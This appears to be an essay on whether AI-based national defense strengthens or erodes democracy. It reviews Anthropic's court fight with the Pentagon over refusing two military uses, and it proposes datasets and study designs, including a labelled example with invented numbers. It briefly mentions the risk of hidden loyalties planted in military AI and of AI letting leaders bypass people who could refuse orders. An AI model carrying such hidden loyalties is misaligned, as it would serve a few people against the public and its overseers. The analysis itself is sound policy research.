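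Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling because it widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of where they stand.

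War seems to have helped the government. In April the same appeals court had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during an active conflict. This resembles Koh's complaint that courts defer to presidents when the country is under threat.

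Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Lin's decision was still in force when the panel ruled, so the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its own purchases but couldn't make its contractors drop the company altogether.

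Anthropic is still in business and has kept its two limits, though it says the fight cost it billions of dollars. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, the National Security Agency started using the company's Mythos model. A firm with something the state can't easily get elsewhere has some of the leverage that soldiers used to have. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised concerns about the two disputed uses.

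Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent companies, so that no single one can plant a hidden loyalty throughout the armed forces. But a government with several suppliers can also replace one that refuses. Refusal would work better if suppliers refused together. According to the Clearinghouse's record, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so in a personal capacity, and it didn't stop OpenAI's deal.

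### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that in a democracy, companies should not decide this. Hegseth said that Trump and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters who dislike Amodei's limits can't remove him. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals case, agreed with Lin that officials can't end a court's review just by mentioning national security. But he argued that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

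The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, the official who ran the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Still, a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval.

This is a strong argument, and anyone who worries about AI-enabled coups has reason to take it seriously. Forethought worries about company executives as much as presidents. An executive with the power to block an army's wrongful actions might also be able to block its legitimate ones.

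The argument is weaker as a defense of what the government did. "Elected officials" includes Congress, but this decision came from the president and an appointed secretary. A rule that permits every lawful use is only as good as the law, and Anthropic doubted that the law on surveillance was good enough. Soldiers can't set policy either, but they have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and armies accept this because it checks commanders. Anthropic went further than soldiers may, because it also ruled out uses that the law might allow.

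Amodei and Hegseth both say that the law should ultimately decide. Amodei wants Congress to make fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. The two disagree about who should decide until such laws exist. Their lawsuits won't settle that, because the question in court is whether the government could punish a company for refusing.

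### Amodei's rule

Before the dispute became public, Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarizes the essay.

He names four dangerous uses. He considers two of them, mass surveillance and mass propaganda, entirely illegitimate when a democracy turns them on its own people. He is less absolute about swarms of fully autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy, because democracies may need them for defense. But he worries that too few people would have a "finger on the button" for these, since a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks protecting civil liberties may take new legislation or even a constitutional amendment.

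His best-known critics mostly attack his motives. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win rules that would hurt open models, which compete with its own. David Sacks accused it of fearmongering to influence regulators when he was Trump's AI adviser. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, but the rule could be good even if LeCun and Sacks are right about the company.

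The Decoder makes a more useful objection, that Anthropic supplied Claude to the government partly through Palantir, whose software Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to find migrants. This breaks neither of Amodei's absolute limits, but a company can keep to them and still help a government become harsher at home. The rule's test is whether a use makes a democracy resemble its enemies. Few single contracts would do that, but many together might.

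The rule is also permissive about what democracies do abroad. Amodei wants their intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and to get information to people whose governments block it. If Artabe and colleagues are right that external threat increases repression, some of those governments would respond by jailing more of their citizens, and could cite a real foreign plot as justification.

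## What observations would show whether AI defense strengthens or erodes democracy?

Suppose that in 2040 a country with AI defenses reports that it stops 95 percent of the drones and missiles fired at it, and that computer intrusions rarely do damage. That would show that the defenses work, but it would be almost no evidence of how they affect the country's politics, because the hopeful and pessimistic accounts of AI defense both assume that attacks fail.

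Supporters and critics also both expect the armed forces to shrink as machines do more of the work. Supporters would take this to mean that the country needs fewer soldiers, while critics would worry that fewer people could refuse an order. A popular government would fit both accounts too, since people might trust it because it has made them safe and left them free, or because they have stopped checking what it does. Surveys during Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 recorded overwhelming support for the war and more trust in political and military institutions, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Domestic Response to Operation “Rising Lion”* (2025).

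A list of a country's AI systems wouldn't show whether AI defense strengthens or erodes its democracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and concludes that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as merged administrative and military systems and gaps in oversight, don't correspond neatly to the type of government. These features also appear in democracies, and a system can help authoritarian rule without being very accurate or advanced.

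### What happens to power once attacks fail

The two accounts differ over what the government does with its new safety, and researchers already collect data on much of this. Stewart's *EmPower Data* (2024) records declarations of emergency and martial law in many countries from 1995 to 2022. Rooney's *Emergency powers in democratic states* (2019) codes the formal rules that apply during emergencies in every democracy from 1800 to 2012. The academic consortium Democratic Erosion keeps a dataset of political events, and its *DEED ACE Codebook* (2025) includes categories for increased surveillance and reduced legislative oversight. V-Dem's codebook (2018) has separate indices for judicial and legislative constraints on the executive.

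The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes military spending by country. Transparency International's Government Defence Integrity Index covers how much of a defense budget is secret. The World Values Survey asks people how much they worry about a war involving their country.

| What to observe | If AI defense strengthens democracy | If it erodes democracy | Existing data |
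|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | They lapse, and nothing similar replaces them. | The government renews or replaces them although attacks fail. | Stewart for declarations, Rooney for the legal rules |
| Security spending and secrecy | Both fall once the system is built. | The secret share grows, even if total spending falls. | SIPRI, Transparency International |
| Use at home | Sensors and software stay on foreign threats. | Police and domestic intelligence agencies get access. | Democratic Erosion |
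| Inspection | Legislators and judges can see how the system works and order it to stop. | Officials refuse them on security grounds. | V-Dem's legislative and judicial indices |
| People who must agree to an order | Many, including some whom the leader can't dismiss | A few people whom the leader appointed | None. Troop numbers are a rough substitute. |
| Perceived danger | It falls as actual danger falls. | It stays high because leaders keep it high. | World Values Survey, national polls |

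Emergency powers are probably the easiest to track, but counting declarations would miss a lot. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines five formerly stable democracies: South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. In India, the government has used so many presidential orders that they amount to undeclared rule by decree. Hungary went from an emergency over migration to one over Covid-19 and then one over the war in Ukraine, so anyone who followed only the pandemic emergency would have recorded a lapse. It would be better to track whether the government still has a specific power, such as suspending laws by decree.

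Even careful statistics on emergencies depend a lot on how researchers do the analysis. Lührmann and Rooney found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent, with the same number of countries and the same years.

**Military spending** is harder to interpret. Under the hopeful account, it should fall because the danger has fallen, but under the pessimistic account it could also fall, because machines may be cheaper than soldiers. Under either account, it could rise for ten years while the government builds the system. SIPRI's figures also leave out most spending on police, which could grow while the army shrinks. The secret share of the budget is a more useful measure, since a safer country should have less to hide.

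**Inspection** requires a record of how the government behaved before it had the new defenses. In 2016 South Korea agreed to host an American missile defense battery, THAAD, in rural Seongju County. The Diplomat (2016) reported that residents said nobody had consulted them and that the county governor learned of the decision from the news. If the government chose the site of an AI system in the same way, that would be bad for local democracy, but it wouldn't show that AI had made local democracy worse.

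V-Dem's separate indices are useful because the parts of a democracy can change at very different speeds. In the United States in 2025, legislative constraints were the worst affected part of democracy and fell to their lowest point in over 100 years, according to Democracy Without Borders, while voting rights changed little or not at all. But the index of legislative constraints measures a legislature's power over the executive in general, so a parliament that questions ministers every week about hospitals and schools could score well while knowing nothing about the country's air defenses.

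**The number of people who must agree to an order** may be the most important thing to observe, but nobody measures it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, share Forethought's worry that AI could let a leader do without the generals and officials who might turn against him.

A researcher could go through the rules for each AI defense system and count the people whose refusal would stop an order, then note how many of them the leader could replace overnight. Troop numbers are a poor substitute for this count, because a system might have 3,000 mechanics who never see an order and only three officers who have to confirm it. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, hesitation within the security forces helped to stop President Yoon when he declared martial law in South Korea, along with mass protest and the efforts of parliament's staff. If machines had surrounded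 the National Assembly, the protesters would have had no such hesitation to take advantage of.

**Perceived danger** has at least two parts, how likely people think an attack is and how much damage they expect, and a shield may affect them differently. *Large-Scale Missile Attack on the Home Front*, from the Israeli national security research institute INSS, found that 61 percent of Israelis in July 2026 thought a large missile attack on the home front was likely or very likely within five years, up from 57 percent in February. Over the same months, the share who expected such an attack to do great damage fell from 66 to 56 percent. A survey that asked only one of these questions would have missed that the two measures moved in opposite directions. The INSS results don't show whether interceptors caused either change.

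Public fear may stay high without the government stoking it, because sirens sound even when interceptors hit their targets. Before blaming leaders, researchers would need to compare what officials said about the danger with what those officials knew.

### Studies that researchers could run

**Countries that adopt at different times.** The most obvious design compares how institutions change in countries that deploy AI defenses with how they change over the same years in countries that haven't yet. The usual way of analyzing this, which economists call staggered adoption, has a known flaw because it partly compares later adopters with earlier ones that are already affected.

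Suppose AI defense slowly makes countries freer. Country A adopted it ten years ago and now gains 0.02 a year on an index of liberty. Country B has just adopted it and gains 0.01 a year. Using A as the baseline makes B's new defenses seem to reduce its liberty by 0.01 a year, though both countries are benefiting.

Newer methods avoid such comparisons. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to redo 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer method reversed the direction of the estimated effect in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons between the two methods, but many of these reversals were probably noise. In only 3 to 4 percent did the direction reverse and the two estimates differ by a statistically significant amount. So the old method is usually all right, but AI defense could be one of the worse cases for it, because the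 effects might keep growing for decades and, if nearly every country eventually adopts AI defense, hardly any will be left for comparison.

Researchers would also have to decide when a country "adopted" AI defense, since AI is often added to existing radars through a software update. Canceled projects might help, because places that nearly got a system can be compared with places that did. As Unbehauen and Decker describe in *Japan Cancels Aegis Ashore*, Japan canceled two planned sites for Aegis Ashore, a land-based missile defense system, in June 2020. The government said it would cost too much to make sure that rocket boosters didn't fall on people's homes. That reason had little to do with how liberal Japan was, so the case meets a requirement for a fair comparison.

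Researchers could compare places inside and outside the defense's coverage, much as studies of Israel have done with rocket threats. *Terrorism and voting* (Getmansky and Zeitzoff, 2014) compared towns inside and outside rocket range. *Echoes of Terrorism* (Bines, 2025), a master's thesis, used a record of every siren since July 2014. Towns between 75 and 150 kilometers from Gaza came within range for the first time that summer. Bines compared how the vote changed in towns where sirens sounded just before the 2015 election and in towns where they didn't. The sirens raised the vote for Likud, Netanyahu's party, by 2.9 percentage points, though Iron Dome intercepted almost all the rockets. Sirens that sounded earlier had no effect.

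*Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer 2024), a doctoral thesis, examines sirens and opinion during the 2014 war. Among Jewish Israelis, 50 more sirens were associated with a 32 percent higher predicted probability of supporting a limited ground operation and a 20 percent lower predicted probability of supporting peace talks with the Palestinian Authority, but not with more support for Netanyahu himself. Singer compared different places at a single time, so the results may reflect views that people in towns near Gaza already held before the war. Bines avoids most of this problem by measuring change within each town.

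Neither study measures the effect of the interceptors. To do that, researchers would need to compare covered towns with uncovered ones that faced the same rocket fire. Israel put its first Iron Dome batteries near Beersheba and Ashkelon in the spring of 2011, when other towns in range had none. But the army could move the batteries wherever it expected rockets, and it had five by the next election in January 2013.

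This kind of study can examine votes, protests, attitudes and local policing, but not courts or the legislature, because people on both sides of the line have the same ones. Comparisons at a boundary also need a lot of data. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (Stommes, Aronow and Sävje 2021) reviewed political science studies that compared cases just above and below a cutoff, and found that most could have detected only large effects. Some countries would have no boundary. Golden Dome, for example, is meant to defend all US territory (Fetter and Wright 2025), so researchers could compare states only if some were protected years before others.

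Surveys before and after deployment are quick, but other events can easily hide the effect of a new defense. More South Koreans supported THAAD in 2017 than in November 2016, according to the Asan Institute's *Changing Tides*. Between those polls, South Korea went through one of the worst political crises in its history, Trump won the American election, and China retaliated against the deployment. Any of these could have changed people's minds.

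A better survey would question the same people before and after deployment, in places that got the system and places that didn't. Researchers could also tell a randomly chosen half how many attacks the system had stopped, then ask everyone whether the government should keep its emergency powers. If the informed half were no more willing than the others to end those powers, that would count against the view that AI defense strengthens democracy. Timing would matter, since Bines's results suggest that a siren's effect fades.

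Buterin expects defenses that people hold themselves to be better for freedom than those the state runs. Researchers could test this by comparing defenses within a single country. For example, some Ukrainian power companies run their own air defense teams, while the military protects other sites. National institutions are the same in both cases, so researchers could compare the systems themselves by looking at who can see the recordings, whether the police ask for them, and how often anyone refuses.

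Comparing countries would be harder. Estonia has a volunteer cyber defense unit in which civilian specialists help protect the country's networks. If Estonia stays freer than a country that relies on a single state agency, that may be because governments that already trust their citizens are more willing to share defense with them. Researchers would have to compare countries that had similar freedom scores before they chose how to organize their defense.

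### An example with invented numbers

The standard method for most of these studies is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places that didn't adopt something from the change in places that did. If 20 countries deployed AI defenses in 2030 and 20 didn't, the estimated effect would be the first group's change in average score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index from 2030 to 2040, minus the second group's change.

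| | 2030 | 2040 | Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 countries without AI defense | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 | |
| 20 countries with AI defense | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 10 of these whose defenses need many people | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| 10 of these whose defenses need few people | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

The countries with AI defense became less liberal, but by less than the others, so the estimated effect is −0.02 − (−0.04) = +0.02. This average combines a gain and a loss, shown in the last two rows, so it should not be read as even mild support for the hopeful account. Compared with countries that had no AI defense, countries gained 0.08 where the defenses employed many people, such as crews for thousands of cheap interceptors, and lost 0.04 where a few hundred people could run everything. A government choosing a nearly automatic system might mistake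 the average for evidence that its choice was safe.

The estimate of +0.02 assumes that without AI defense, the adopting countries would also have fallen by 0.04. If they would have fallen by only 0.02, the true effect is zero, and if they would have fallen by 0.06, it is +0.04. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before adoption, but *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that this doesn't guarantee they would have continued to do so without AI defense.

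This weakness is common. Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, reanalyzed 49 political science studies that used similar methods. Only a few showed clear signs that the groups they compared had not been moving in parallel, but most had too little data to rule out that a realistic difference in trends had produced the whole result.

Uncertainty in the scores could also hide the effect of +0.02. V-Dem's likely range for the United States in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, or about 0.055 either way. If every country's score were that uncertain and the errors were independent, the average of 20 scores would be uncertain by about 0.012, and an estimate that combines four such averages by about 0.025, which is larger than the effect. Errors for the same country probably persist from year to year, so some would cancel when scores from different years are compared,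 but countries' scores also change for many reasons unrelated to defense.

The gap between the two groups of adopters is 0.12, more than three times its uncertainty of about 0.035 on the same assumptions. So it could be easier to find out whether the kind of defense matters than whether AI defense helps on average. But countries that choose nearly automatic defenses might already differ from the others, for instance because they are richer or have fewer young people to recruit, so each group should have its own comparison countries. The analysis is also worth repeating with a second set of scores, such as International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices* (2026), which cover 1975 to 2025.

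### Why the answer will be hard to get

Twenty adopting countries by 2030 is optimistic. Perhaps only two or three will have defenses good enough to matter, and standard statistical tests become unreliable with so few. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated studies of a treatment with no effect, each with 100 untreated cases and between one and five treated ones. A test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time gave one in 84 percent of the simulations with one treated case, 35 percent with two and 15 percent with five. Other methods do better but rely on stronger assumptions, for example that the treated country's politics is about as volatile as everyone else's, which would be hard to justify for Israel or Ukraine.

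Institutions also change slowly. V-Dem finds that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. A study that found no effect five years after deployment would fit both accounts, since neither implies that courts or parliaments respond at once.

The countries that most need defenses will probably get them first. If danger concentrates power, as Gibler argues, a country that deploys interceptors because its neighbor is massing troops will probably centralize at the same time, and a careless researcher would blame the interceptors. A researcher could also wrongly credit the defenses with improving liberty if a country deployed them at the worst moment of a crisis and its liberties recovered as the crisis passed.

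Countries that adopt AI defense for reasons other than a new threat would be more informative. Fetter and Wright think Israel's success with missile defense was a major factor in Trump's order for an American shield, so the United States may be copying a system more than responding to a new danger. But the country's score fell by 0.18 in 2025, the year of the order, long before any new interceptor could have had an effect. A study that dated American adoption from the order would attribute the whole fall to AI defense.

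AI will also affect politics in ways unrelated to defense, including through job losses, propaganda, polarization and governments that can't keep up with technology companies. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, presents a pilot index of how exposed 27 countries are to such effects. Denmark had the healthiest score, 86.2, and China had the worst, 28.6. A country that adopts AI defense quickly will probably also adopt AI quickly in offices and the media, so researchers would have to separate these effects from those of AI defense.

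The pilot index isn't yet good enough to do that. New Zealand falls from 10th to 19th if the scores are combined in another reasonable way. The index also leaves out AI use inside the executive branch, which is closest to what worries people about AI defense, though its creators hope to add it.

### Which signs come early

Some of the evidence could appear within two or three years. Even before an automated system is first used, laws, contracts and military rules show who can stop it. Ukraine could be an early test of emergency powers, because its parliament must renew martial law every 90 days. If most attacks failed while Russia stayed hostile, each vote would show whether legislators thought the defenses were good enough for normal politics to resume. Surveys can show within months whether people feel safer, though a single survey taken soon after an attack could mislead.

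Bad signs may be more informative than good ones in these first years. If the police gain access to the air defense cameras in the second year, that decision would be hard to explain if AI defense strengthens democracy. If they don't, the government may simply have had no reason to ask. The best early evidence that AI defense strengthens democracy is a government giving up a power it could easily have kept, because it loses something by doing so.

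Overall democracy scores will probably take decades to provide useful evidence. Spending data will too, because the construction years have to pass first. Much secret activity may stay hidden for a long time, since the United States generally waits 25 years before automatically declassifying documents. It will also take a long time to learn what happens when almost nobody is left who could refuse an order. Snell and colleagues argue for watching small early triggers, because a shift toward authoritarian rule may be harder to reverse with AI than in the past.

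Researchers can collect baseline data before any of this evidence arrives. Stewart's records of emergencies end in 2022 and Rooney's records of rules end in 2012, so neither yet covers the years just before AI defenses spread. Nobody has counted how many people can stop an order in today's air defenses, most of which still have human crews. Without these figures, researchers will not be able to tell later how much has changed.
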